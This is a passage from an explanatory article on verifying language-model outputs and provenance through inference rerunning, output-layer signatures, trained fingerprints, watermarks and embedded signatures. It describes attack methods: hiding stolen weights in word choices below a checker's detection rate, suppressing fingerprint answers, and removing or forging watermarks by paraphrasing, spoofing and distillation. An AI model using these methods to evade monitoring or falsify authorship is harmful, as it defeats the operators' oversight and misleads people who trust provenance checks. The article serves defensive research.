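The test may fail to recognise a substitute even when it examines one, especially if the answer is short. If it recognises 80% of the substitutes it examines, the 39% falls to 33%. A service that reran 10,000 honest answers a day with a false-alarm rate of 1% would also have about 100 false alarms to investigate daily, so it makes sense to combine evidence from many answers before accusing anyone.

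The selection must also be random and secret. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker who can predict which answers the checker will select can cheat on all the others. They also assume a log of requests, answers and seeds that the attacker can't alter.

### Catching stolen weights in ordinary answers

Rinberg and colleagues developed their check to stop an intruder who controls a server from stealing the model's weights by hiding them in its answers. The intruder could encode the weights by choosing between plausible words, for example "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. The answers would look normal, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. A checker with the seed can work out which word the server should have chosen.

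One estimate for Qwen3-30B-A3B is that the check would limit the intruder to less than 0.5% of the information the answers could otherwise carry. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The intruder can still hide some data among the harmless mismatches that rounding causes.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous, and got a false alarm in at least 98% of honest runs of 250 answers. Their own method counts the answers that contain mismatches at wide gaps, and raises an alarm only when such answers become more common than in honest traffic. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1% if the prompts and the serving system stay similar to those used for calibration.

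This method caught every simulated intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the tests. An intruder who knew the seed could do better by changing a word only where another word was nearly tied with it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this intruder sent about 0.03 bits per token through 250 answers without detection. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit signing key would take only about 8,400. A developer should therefore keep its signing key off the server that runs the model, even if it checks some of the answers by rerunning them.

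### Hidden states and zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can make checking faster by sending some of the model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates internally. Altering the model changes these numbers even when the chosen word stays the same. Karvonen and colleagues compressed them into a short fingerprint for each token, which the checker compared with its own. This let the checker detect the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens instead of 300. SVIP, another scheme for open-source models, combines hidden states with a secret to identify the model.

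A hidden-state check can't show that the model chose the words. A provider could write an answer by hand, run it through the correct model and send the resulting fingerprint, which would match. The check would still stop a provider from saving money by using a cheaper model, because the provider would have to run the expensive one as well.

Rerunning an answer or comparing fingerprints requires the model's weights, but anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof without them. The provider commits to a set of weights, then proves mathematically that those weights gave the stated result, without revealing them.

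Generating these proofs takes far too long for a chat service. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. A 2024 system took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparing commitments. At that speed, if every token needed its own pass, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days, not counting the commitments.

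## Can a model be recognised without an attached tag?

A model can often be recognised without a tag, though less reliably than with a signature. A developer can recognise its model from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, because the model's final layer restricts them to a particular shape. If an interface returns only text, the developer can instead ask secret questions that it trained the model to answer in a certain way. Neither method needs a signing service or special hardware, but someone who has the weights can usually defeat both.

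### Why a model's scores lie on an ellipse

Before choosing each token, a language model converts its hidden state, a list of d numbers, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The model's width, d, is usually a few thousand, and the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens or more.

As Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, the last two steps of this calculation give the scores a recognisable shape. The model first normalises the hidden state, which means rescaling it to a fixed length, so every hidden state lies on the surface of a sphere. The output layer then stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere into an ellipse with d dimensions:

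scores = W(γ ⊙ x + β)

Here x is the normalised hidden state, with its length set to 1 for simplicity. The learned values γ and β stretch and shift it (⊙ multiplies two lists number by number), and the matrix W converts the result into token scores. Two separately trained models have different γ, β and W, so their ellipses almost certainly differ.

To check an output, the verifier reverses the output layer and measures the length of the result. Suppose a toy model has a width of 2, and its output layer multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 2. The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and gives the scores (1.8, 1.6). Dividing by 3 and 2 recovers (0.6, 0.8), so these scores pass. If somebody changes them to (1.8, 1.0), the same division gives (0.6, 0.5). Its length is about 0.78, so the distance from the ellipse is about 0.22 and the scores fail.

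Interfaces usually return the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the scores. These differ from the scores by a constant, which the verifier can remove by subtracting the average. The check works on a single token position and needs only the final layer's parameters, not the prompt or the rest of the weights.

Researchers already knew of a simpler pattern, the linear signature. When a model with a width of 4,096 produces 100,000 scores, they always lie in a flat region with 4,096 dimensions. This region also identifies the model, but an attacker can work it out from about 4,096 outputs and then invent new scores inside it.

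Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipse on four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' flat regions, so that the linear signature could no longer distinguish them. Each output was still several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to any other model's ellipse. The check also distinguished the final Olmo 2 checkpoint from the one saved just before it.

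### Does the ellipse work like a MAC?

Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipse to a message authentication code. The ellipse is the secret key, the list of probabilities is the message, and the list's position on the ellipse serves as the tag. Checking an output takes little computation for anyone who has the ellipse, and nobody has published a practical way to forge a large model's output without it.

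But the ellipse authenticates much less than a MAC over a complete reply. It covers the probabilities at one position, not the token the service chose. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, the same valid list of probabilities could accompany either answer.

An attacker can also collect genuine lists from many conversations and arrange them so that the most likely tokens spell out a sentence the model never wrote. Each list passes the check because it is genuine. The provider can't prevent this replay by adding a counter or a hash of the earlier text, because the model's calculation determines where each output falls on the ellipse.

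One proposed defence is to keep a database of everything the provider has ever sent, which would be expensive. The other is to have a second model try to reconstruct the earlier text from a list of probabilities, which contains a lot of information about that text, and look for contradictions with the claimed conversation. This could expose a crude forgery, but it gives statistical evidence rather than a definite pass or fail.

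The paper also describes a hypothetical law requiring providers to share their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied sending it, the third party could check the probabilities. But the third party could forge them too, as anyone who holds a shared key can. It would only need to choose a point on the sphere and apply the output layer to it.

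The paper acknowledges that a real MAC would be more secure. But nearly every modern model already has an ellipse, so the ellipse can identify outputs from a provider that never intended to sign them.

### How hard is it to copy an ellipse?

An attacker without the weights can try to calculate the ellipse from the model's outputs. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d+3)/2 unknown values, and each output supplies one equation for solving them. The attacker therefore needs 512 × 515 / 2 = 131,840 outputs for a model with a width of 512, and about 8.4 million for one with a width of 4,096.

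The attacker also needs many requests for each output, because an interface typically reveals only a few probabilities at a time. The total cost rises slightly faster than the cube of the width. Finlayson and colleagues estimated it from OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Up to 4,650 (estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
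| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The attacker then has to solve about d² equations in d² unknowns. The usual methods take time proportional to (d²)³, or d⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. The researchers accurately recovered the ellipse of a tiny model with a width of 64, and timed the calculation for widths up to 256. By extending the trend, they estimated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, though they warn that this is a very rough guess.

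These obstacles are large, but they aren't a cryptographic guarantee. Adding six bits to a MAC key also multiplies the work of guessing it by 64 and adds almost no work for the developer, whereas doubling a model's width makes it much more expensive to train and run. A MAC's tags reveal practically nothing about the key, however many the attacker collects, but enough outputs determine the ellipse completely. Somebody may find a faster way to fit the ellipse, and nobody has proved that an attacker must find all of it to forge one output. The authors therefore call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable.

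### Models that share a final layer

The ellipse depends only on the final normalisation and output layer, so models that share these have the same ellipse even if their other weights differ. Some fine-tuning methods change only the earlier layers, so a developer that made ten specialised models this way couldn't use the ellipse to tell which one had answered. If an intruder planted a hidden behaviour in the earlier layers, the outputs would still pass the check. Olmo 2's last two checkpoints had different ellipses because training changed the final layer between the two.

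Few customers can get the probabilities needed for the check. In 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that returned them, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. Providers have good reason to withhold them, because attackers can use them to steal a model's final layer or reconstruct a hidden prompt.

Some of the same researchers later developed a method that needs only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can produce only a tiny share of all possible orders. A toy model with seven tokens and a width of 3, for example, could produce 352 of the 5,040. A developer could use this to check a file that somebody claims is its leaked model. If the file's final layer can't produce an order that the real service has returned, the file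 isn't an exact copy.

The paper proves that finding a final layer with the same set of possible orders is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. This result is stronger than the one for ellipses, but it concerns copying the whole set, and whether an attacker could forge a single order is still unknown. The interface would also have to return long lists of tokens. Distinguishing one order produced by Olmo 3 8B from those its instruction-trained version could produce required the top 2,481 tokens and about half an hour of computing.

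A ranking signature is also easy to erase with a little extra training. One training step on a small model changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, but afterwards the model could not produce any of the 100 complete rankings tested. This sensitivity helps a developer distinguish two checkpoints, but it also lets a thief remove the signature.

### Teaching a model secret answers

A developer can train its model to give particular answers to secret questions, then use those answers to recognise a stolen copy that somebody has modified. These trained responses are one kind of fingerprint. For example, the developer might teach the model to answer an obscure question about Jupiter's weather with "Without a doubt". If the developer later suspects that another company's service runs a copy, it can ask the question and look for that answer, using only ordinary access to the service.

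Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, describe two cases from 2024 that show why developers want to recognise models without an attached tag. The makers of Llama3-V withdrew the model after outsiders used its answers to show that it came from another open model. An anonymous user published miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and it turned out to be a private model that a company had shared with early customers.

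Unlike the keys in most earlier examples, these secrets are in the model's weights, so a thief may be able to extract them.

### How can a judge tell a real fingerprint from an invented one?

A fingerprint is useful evidence only if a dishonest company can't use one to claim someone else's model. The company could ask a competitor's model ten strange questions, write down the answers, and falsely claim to have planted them. The model would then give the same answers in front of a judge.

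Methods that compare models without any special training can have a similar weakness. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on HuRef, which calculates a fingerprint from a model's weights and a chosen input. The attacker chose an input that made Qwen1.5-7B look closely related to Llama2-7B, without changing either model.

Chain & Hash, a Microsoft method, tries to prevent false claims by taking the choice of answers away from the claimant. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, start with a list of questions and a list of 256 possible answers. A hash then selects the answer to each question:

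answer number = H(question ‖ all questions ‖ all answers) mod 256

Changing one question changes the hash for all of them. A claimant who wants ten particular answers would have to try about 256¹⁰, or 2⁸⁰, sets of questions, which is impractical.

The method accepts a claim if at least two of the ten answers match, because later changes to the model may have erased the others. The paper estimates that an unrelated model would pass by chance about once in 22,000 tests, assuming the claimant chose the questions without looking at the model's answers.

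A dishonest claimant could instead record the answers to 20 questions from the permitted list and then try different sets of ten. There are 184,756 possible sets, each with about a 1 in 1,500 chance of producing two matches, so a laptop could find a successful set in seconds. Requiring all ten answers to match would stop this, but then a thief could defeat a genuine claim by altering the model so that it no longer gives one of the answers.

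Russinovich and colleagues propose settling competing claims by checking whose fingerprint appears in the earliest public version of the model. This works well when a company has fine-tuned somebody else's model and added its own fingerprint, because the original won't contain that fingerprint. It doesn't stop the claimant with 20 recorded answers, who can choose questions that already work on the original.

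A better remedy is for the developer to register its questions before releasing the model. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the owner sends a hash of its identity and secret settings to a trusted timestamping service. The hash fixes the questions without revealing them. A claimant who searched for successful questions after the release would have no timestamp from before it.

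### Why each question is good for one test

When a developer sends a test question to a suspect service, the operator can record it and then block it, share it with other thieves, or train the model to forget the answer. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore advise owners to assume that each question works only once.

The solution is to plant many more question-answer pairs. Earlier methods with natural-sounding questions noticeably damaged the model after about 256 pairs, partly because the answers were random words. Nasery and colleagues instead choose answers that are unusual but sensible, which requires a smaller change to the model. They planted 24,576 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant loss of quality. When they planted 8,192 and then fine-tuned the model on other data, more than 60% survived. That leaves at least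 4,900 working questions, enough for 490 tests of ten questions each, although the developer wouldn't know in advance which ones had survived.

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps part of the secret outside the model. A registration authority uses HMAC to derive the settings of a small encoder from a secret key. The encoder scrambles a text, and the owner trains the model to recover the original. In a later dispute, the judge picks a text that nobody has used before, so a thief who saw an earlier test in court wouldn't know it. The judge scrambles this text with the encoder, sends it to the suspect model, and concludes that the model is a copy if the reply is close enough to the original text.

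The researchers made the encoder a small linear network because models learned too slowly with AES, a standard encryption method. HMAC protects the step that generates the encoder from the key, but it doesn't make the scrambling as strong as real encryption. The researchers report a 100% success rate on 12 models against more than ten attacks, though an independent test found much weaker results for some models.

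### Tracing a leak to one customer

A developer that shares its weights with several customers can train each copy to give preset answers to a different set of questions. If a pirated service gives the preset answers from customer B's copy, the leak probably came from B, though a thief may have stolen the file without B's knowledge.

Customers can defeat a simple version of this by working together. Suppose A, B and C each have a copy with its own questions. They run all three copies and return whichever answer at least two of them give. When the developer asks one of B's questions, only B's copy gives the secret answer, so the other two copies outvote it. The customers could also refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree.

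Nasery and colleagues counter this by placing each question in a random selection of copies. They simulated 2,048 customers and gave each question a 24.3% chance of being in any one copy. With 2,048 questions, each copy contains about 500. Any three colluding customers share about 29 questions, and since all three copies give the same answer to these, neither a vote nor a refusal rule removes them. An innocent customer's copy would contain only about 7 of the 29. In the simulations, the developer almost always identified at least one of three colluders once it had more than 2,048 questions.

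By the paper's formula for how many questions are enough, going from three colluders to five multiplies the number by about 770. The paper argues that large groups are unlikely because running five models for every request costs five times as much as running one. Chain & Hash deals with collusion by giving every pair of copies at least two questions in common, which would take about 4.2 million questions for 2,048 customers.

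### What a thief can do to the answers

Many people who modify a model aren't trying to hide where it came from, but they can still erase its fingerprint. Hong and colleagues tested several fingerprinting methods on models that had been fine-tuned, compressed, pruned (had some weights removed) or merged (had their weights combined with another model's). On Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate of one method, iSeal, was 90% before any changes and 80% after one round of fine-tuning, but zero after every merge. On Llama 3 8B, it was only 10% before any changes.

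The SimPrint method succeeded in every test on three models, though these results come from its own designers. It spreads a 64-bit identity over 192 ordinary questions, each with two reasonable answers. Each set of eight answers forms one symbol, and an error-correcting code can recover the identity even if eight of the 24 symbols are wrong. Only about half the questions require a change to the model, since it already gives the desired answer to the rest.

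Thieves who know a developer may test the model can also alter its answers. Russinovich and colleagues found that when another model paraphrased every answer, Chain & Hash fell from near-perfect recognition to two correct answers out of ten, just enough for a successful claim. They argue that paraphrasing every answer would be expensive, and that a thief with a good enough paraphrasing model might as well use that model.

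Nasery and colleagues tested less compute-intensive attacks on ten fingerprinting methods. They assumed that the thief had the weights and knew how the method worked, but didn't know the secret questions. Some attacks avoided the model's most probable words, because memorised answers tend to be unusually probable. Others filtered out unnatural questions. The attacks suppressed every fingerprint answer for eight of the ten methods, including Chain & Hash, and 94% and 65% of the answers for the other two, with little loss of quality for ordinary users. The developer can respond by accepting any answer that contains the right keyword, but this increases the risk of a false match, and stronger versions of the attacks still worked.

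If a suspect service gives the expected answers to questions the developer registered before release, that is good evidence of copying. If it doesn't, the developer learns very little, because the service may be running a different model or filtering the answers of a stolen one.

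## Can a watermark do the work of a signature?

A watermark stays in a text even when somebody copies the words without the attached signature. It can show that a passage probably came from a developer's model, but it can't show that the wording is unchanged. Developers design watermarks to survive editing, so a watermark can remain after an edit that reverses the meaning. Attackers have also learned to imitate some watermarks without the key. Some researchers instead hide real signatures inside generated text, but the design that combines a signature with tolerance for editing is still only theoretical.

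### How a key steers the choice of words

To watermark a text, the developer gives a secret key to the code that picks each token. The code feeds the key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, which assigns each candidate token a number that looks random to anyone without the key. The code then favours candidates with high numbers.

The detector has the same key, and the preceding tokens are in the text, so it can recalculate the numbers without the prompt or the model. If the chosen tokens have high numbers more often than chance would explain, the text probably contains the watermark.

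*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early method. At each position, the pseudorandom numbers divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the code adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token. With δ = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. When the choice is between one green token and one red, this raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88% if the two were equally likely, but only from 1% to 7% if the red token's probability was 99%.

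The watermark is strong in an essay, where many different words would work, and weak in a list of dates, where few would. Every method of this kind depends on this freedom of choice, which cryptographers call entropy.

### 140 green tokens out of 200

To test a text, the detector counts the green tokens and calculates a z-score, which measures how far the count is from what chance would give:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

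Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose the green list contains half the vocabulary and a text has 200 tokens. Somebody writing without the key would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the text has 140, then z = 40/7.1, or about 5.7. Only about one in 130 million texts written without the key would score that high by chance.

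Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss a threshold of 4, which a text of this length reaches with 129 green tokens. At that threshold, the false-positive rate is about 3 in 100,000.

These figures assume that each token's colour is independent of the others, which isn't quite true. A text that repeats a phrase also repeats its colours, so careful detectors count each repeated context only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that the z-score is imprecise and gives more false positives than expected. An exact binomial test can replace it, but that test is strictly valid only if the scheme colours each token independently instead of fixing the size of the green list. A developer should therefore measure the false-positive rate on human writing before quoting odds of one in 130 million to a court or a university.

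Even an accurate false-positive rate applies only to people who write without knowledge of the watermark. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, call this guarantee soundness and distinguish it from unforgeability, which must also hold against an attacker who has studied watermarked text. A secure MAC would resist such an attacker, but if a forger learns which tokens are green and deliberately uses 140 of them, the watermark detector will report the same z-score of 5.7.

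### Leaving the model's probabilities alone

Green lists change how often the model uses each word, which can lower the quality of the text. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that avoids this. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, give the rule as

next token = the token v with the largest value of r(v)^(1/p(v))

where p(v) is the model's probability for the token and r(v) is its pseudorandom number, between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 0.8 and "big" 0.2, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9. The values are 0.5^1.25 ≈ 0.42 and 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, so the code picks "big". Over many different contexts, it still picks "large" 80% of the time.

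The detector adds up −log(1 − r) over all the tokens in the text. In ordinary writing each token contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens score about 200, and watermarked text scores higher. But the same key and preceding words always give the same numbers, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same answer. Meta's *TextSeal* (2026) restores some variety by switching at random between two keys.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, picks each token through a tournament. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes the process:

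1. The code draws a large set of candidates from the model's probabilities. The same token can appear many times.
2. It pairs the candidates at random. The key gives each token a number for that round, and the higher number wins.
3. The winners meet in the next round, where the key gives every token a new number. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

In the common version, each number is just 0 or 1, and a coin toss settles ties. Thirty-one rounds would need 2³¹ candidates, over two billion, so the software calculates the result of each round directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula:

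new probability = old probability × (1 + g − r)

Here g is the token's number and r is the combined probability of all tokens whose number is 1. Suppose "large" has a probability of 60% and the number 0, while "big" has a probability of 40% and the number 1. The probability of "large" falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 36%. If the numbers are swapped, it rises to 84%, and if both tokens have the same number, it stays at 60%. These four equally likely cases average to 60%, the original probability. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general proof that the tournament preserves the model's probabilities on average over random keys.

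Extra rounds help less and less, because each one tends to leave the remaining choice more lopsided. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) analyses this effect and argues for a weaker mark in each round.

The simplest detector counts the 1s. A 200-token text with 31 rounds has 6,200 numbers, about 3,100 of which should be 1s if there is no watermark. Google's researchers also proposed a detector that learns from examples. TextSeal avoids this detector because its error rate depends on the texts used to train it, and a false positive may mean accusing somebody wrongly.

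Google also tested SynthID-Text in a live experiment with feedback on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and found that the watermark did not reduce their quality. This is good evidence that developers can watermark a busy service without annoying its users, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone could remove or forge the watermark.

### Watermarks that nobody can notice

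A watermark can preserve the model's probabilities for each answer and still leave a visible pattern across many answers, as Aaronson's does when a user repeats a prompt. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set a stricter standard, undetectability. It requires that an observer without the key be unable to tell whether the watermark is on, even after sending the model as many prompts as they like and using any realistic amount of computing.

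Undetectability is the strongest guarantee of text quality in the field, since a difference that nobody can detect can't bother a reader. But it doesn't by itself prevent forgery. According to Lin and colleagues, only two earlier undetectable schemes also guaranteed unforgeability. Both hid a digital signature in the text and lost their tolerance for editing as a result.

### What one changed word does to the score

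Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of medical advice that include the sentence "Never take these tablets with alcohol." Someone changes "Never" to "Always" and publishes it. If the green list at each position depends on the previous four tokens, the edit can change the colour of the new word and the four tokens after it. In the worst case for the detector, all five go from green to red. The number of green tokens then falls from 140 to 135 and the z-score from 5.7 to 4.9, still well above the detection threshold of 4.

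In piggyback spoofing, an attacker puts a dangerous sentence into watermarked text, using the genuine watermark instead of imitating one. The detector still finds the watermark because the model wrote nearly all of the text, but a reader who takes that result as proof of authorship will blame the developer for the dangerous sentence. A MAC over the same text would fail verification if even one letter changed.

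Developers can't fix this by raising the threshold, because a threshold high enough to reject the altered advice would also reject many genuine texts with harmless corrections. The detector would need to distinguish edits that change the meaning from edits that don't. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), An and colleagues tried to do this by training a model to respond to the first kind of edit and not the second. This improves the trade-off, but the watermark then depends on a learned model to assess meaning, and that model can make mistakes.

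A watermark also can't detect replay, because it is designed to survive copying. If somebody reposts last year's advice as today's, the watermark is still valid.

### How often rewriting removes the mark

Anyone who wants to hide the source of a text can ask another language model to rewrite it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared five ways of removing six kinds of watermark, with detectors set to target a 1% false-positive rate. Plain rewriting by a language model worked best when the text also had to keep its quality.

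On one set of prompts, Li and colleagues used an open-source version of SynthID-Text with two models. The detector recognised 192 of 200 texts before they were rewritten. Rewriting removed the watermark from 178 of them, and 170 of those also passed a quality check. Across three models, rewriting defeated the detector for 81% to 97% of the SynthID texts it had recognised, and for 67% to 88% of the green-list texts.

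A more technical attack, which used the original model's token scores to choose its edits, removed 186 of 191 SynthID marks, but only 49 of the resulting texts passed the quality check. The check relied on an automatic judge, with no independent human ratings, so the exact number of usable texts is uncertain. Even so, the results show that a missing watermark is weak evidence that a model didn't write a text.

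### Forging a mark without the key

In spoofing, the attacker puts a developer's watermark on text that the developer's model didn't generate. The attacker doesn't need the key, only a good enough idea of which words the watermark favours. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) contrasts the original green-list scheme with the simplest kind, which uses the same list at every position. With a fixed list, a large sample of answers should reveal which words the model overuses. If the list changes with the preceding tokens, the attacker has more to learn.

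Li and colleagues tested two of these attacks on four settings of a green-list watermark, with 100 forged texts in each. One attack, De-Mark, queries the model and uses the token scores it returns to infer the watermark's rule. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of De-Mark's forgeries, and 47% to 64% passed both the detector and the quality check. The other attack used only samples of text, and the detector accepted at most 1% of its forgeries. Withholding token scores, as most commercial providers already do, therefore removes one effective method of forgery.

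*RLSpoofer* (2026) reports an attack that forges watermarks without the watermark's rule or access to the detector. It uses a small model, with 4 billion parameters, trained on only 100 pairs of human text and watermarked rewrites. Its forgeries succeeded 62% of the time against the PF-Watermark scheme, while an earlier method trained on 10,000 examples succeeded 6% of the time. The result is for one scheme, but it suggests that developers can't rely on attackers needing huge amounts of data.

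### Student models that inherit a watermark

A model trained on watermarked text can learn to reproduce the watermark. Researchers call this radioactivity and first studied it as a way to detect distillation. If a competitor trains a student model on answers from a developer's model, the student's text may contain traces of the developer's watermark.

*DITTO* (2025) turns the same effect into an attack. The attacker trains a student model on a trusted company's output and then has it write fake news, which the company's detector attributes to the company. The attack works on both green-list schemes and sampling-based schemes like Aaronson's, and the attacker can strengthen the watermark without an obvious loss of quality.

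The developer kept its key in the code that picks the next token, but the student has learned the key's effects in its weights. Changing the key doesn't erase them. To reject the student's text, the developer would have to stop accepting the old key, and so also reject every genuine text watermarked with it.

Some developers train a watermark into a model's weights because anyone who downloads the weights can run them with sampling code that adds no watermark. The learned watermark still appears in that case, though further training can weaken it. But anyone with the weights can also produce watermarked text on any subject, so the watermark is poor evidence of who ran the model.

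### One key per customer

A developer can limit the damage from forgery by using a different watermark key for each customer, derived from a master key as described earlier. An attacker who studies the answers from their own account then learns only that account's mark, so any forgery can be traced to them. To frame another customer, they would need a collection of that customer's answers.

More keys mean more chances of a false match, because the detector has to try each one. If a developer gives each of a million customers a key and keeps the z-score threshold at 4, a single human-written essay would match about 30 keys by accident. Keeping the chance of any false match to 1 in 1,000 requires a false-positive rate of about one in a billion per key, which means a threshold of about 6.

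The text with 140 green tokens scores 5.7, so it would no longer count as watermarked. If 70% of the tokens are green, the developer needs 225 tokens to reach a score of 6, compared with 100 for a score of 4. The longer minimum matters fairly little for an essay, but it rules out many short replies.

Using separate keys for ten checkpoints multiplies the false-positive rate by only ten. However, as with any derived key, a match shows which key the code used but doesn't show which checkpoint was running.

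The developer could instead use one key and encode a customer number in the watermark. Twenty bits are enough to number a million customers. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tests messages of 16, 32 and 64 bits. Its version of SynthID-Text worked best with about 100 rounds, far more than for a watermark that carries no message. Both approaches let the developer trace an anonymous text to a customer, which users may not expect.

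### What happens if the detector is public?

Most providers keep their detectors private. The watermark key works like a MAC key, so anyone who has it can make the mark as well as check it. Even a detector that hides the key could help an attacker, who can edit a text and see whether the score changes.

Milis and colleagues measured how much access to a detector helps an attacker, using Aaronson's method with one key and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. They compared an attacker who had no detector with one who got a yes or no answer and one who could see the score of every token.

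| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Score of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewriting | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of the words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rewriting | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of the words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

A yes-or-no detector helped these attackers little, particularly with forgery. Token scores helped them a lot, and a detector that returns an exact probability reveals nearly as much as the scores do.

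Milis and colleagues propose a watermark with two keys. The developer publishes one and keeps the other secret, and the selection code picks each token using one of the two at random. Anyone can test a text with the public key. The developer tests it with both keys and compares the scores, which should be about equal in a genuine text. A forger who uses the public key raises only that key's score.

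To decide whether a gap is suspicious, the developer takes the difference between the two scores for each token and repeatedly flips the signs of these differences at random. If the random flips rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, somebody has probably tampered with the text. Without this check, the strongest forgery attack in the tests succeeded on almost all texts, and the check caught most of those forgeries.

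Splitting the signal makes it easier to remove. With two keys, the success rate of blind rewriting rose from 70.4% to 82.0%. Ordinary human text can also fail either of the developer's two tests, which doubles the false-positive rate to 2 in 1,000. Comparing the scores is also unlikely to catch the change from "Never" to "Always", because an editor who ignores the detector affects both halves about equally. Milis and colleagues don't claim their method is unforgeable, since it depends on keeping half of the mark secret.

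### Hiding a real signature in the words

With a digital signature, a developer can publish the key for checking a watermark without letting anyone forge it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes how to hide a signature in the text through rejection sampling. In a simple version, the developer signs the opening of an answer and then has the model write the rest in short passages. The software computes a one-bit hash of each passage and keeps the passage if the hash matches the next bit of the signature. Otherwise, the model rewrites the passage.

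Each passage encodes one bit of the signature, and the model needs two tries on average to generate a passage that encodes the right bit. If each passage has five tokens, a 512-bit signature fills 2,560 tokens, and the model has to generate about twice that many. Some passages, such as famous quotations, allow almost no variation, so Fairoze and colleagues add error correction to handle them.

The checker extracts the signature and tests it against the opening with the public key. This authenticates the signed words as an ordinary signature would. Changing "Never" to "Always" in the opening would make the check fail, but so would correcting a typing error. Milis and colleagues conclude that current methods of this kind either tolerate very little editing or are impractical when the model has few choices of wording.

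*DHMark* (2026) uses public keys in a more statistical way. Anyone can calculate a label for each candidate token, and the generator favours tokens whose labels match an authorised message. The scheme ties the watermark to the prompt, the model's identifier and the sampling settings, which is more context than most watermarks include. It separates the signing key from the sampling key, so the computer that runs the model needs only the sampling key.

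Someone who finds a copied paragraph won't know the prompt or settings, so the verifier relies on records in a registry. The detector still tests for more matches than chance would give, so a text with one altered word could pass, as it could with a green list.

### Signatures that tolerate small edits

Lin and colleagues looked for a way to keep both the signature and the tolerance for editing. Their scheme, published in February 2026, has three main guarantees besides undetectability:

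- **Robustness:** a text passes if it is close to something the model wrote.
- **Unforgeability:** a text passes only if it is close to something the model wrote, even if the attacker has the public key and has collected many genuine answers.
- **Recoverability:** the checker can reconstruct the model's original wording from the edited text.

The scheme divides an answer into blocks of equal length and hides a signature of each block in the next one. The signature covers a hash that lets the checker tell not only whether two texts are identical, as an ordinary hash does, but also whether they differ in just a few places.

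To check two neighbouring blocks, the verifier extracts the hash and signature from the second block, confirms the signature with the public key, and uses the hash to test whether the first block is close to the original. An attacker can't attach the signature to an unrelated text because the hash won't match that text, and can't replace the hash because the signature would no longer be valid.

Suppose someone changes "Never take these tablets with alcohol" in the first block to "Always take these tablets with alcohol." The block still passes, because only one word differs from the original. But the verifier can also recover the original block without the prompt or the model. A newspaper could then print the original sentence beside the altered one. This is the best answer so far to edits that reverse the meaning, since people can judge the change for themselves.

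The last block of a passage lacks this protection, because its signature would be in the next block, which doesn't exist. Checking a longer chain protects more blocks but not the last one, so an attacker who wanted to change the passage's meaning would do better to change it at the end.

### What the robust signature needs

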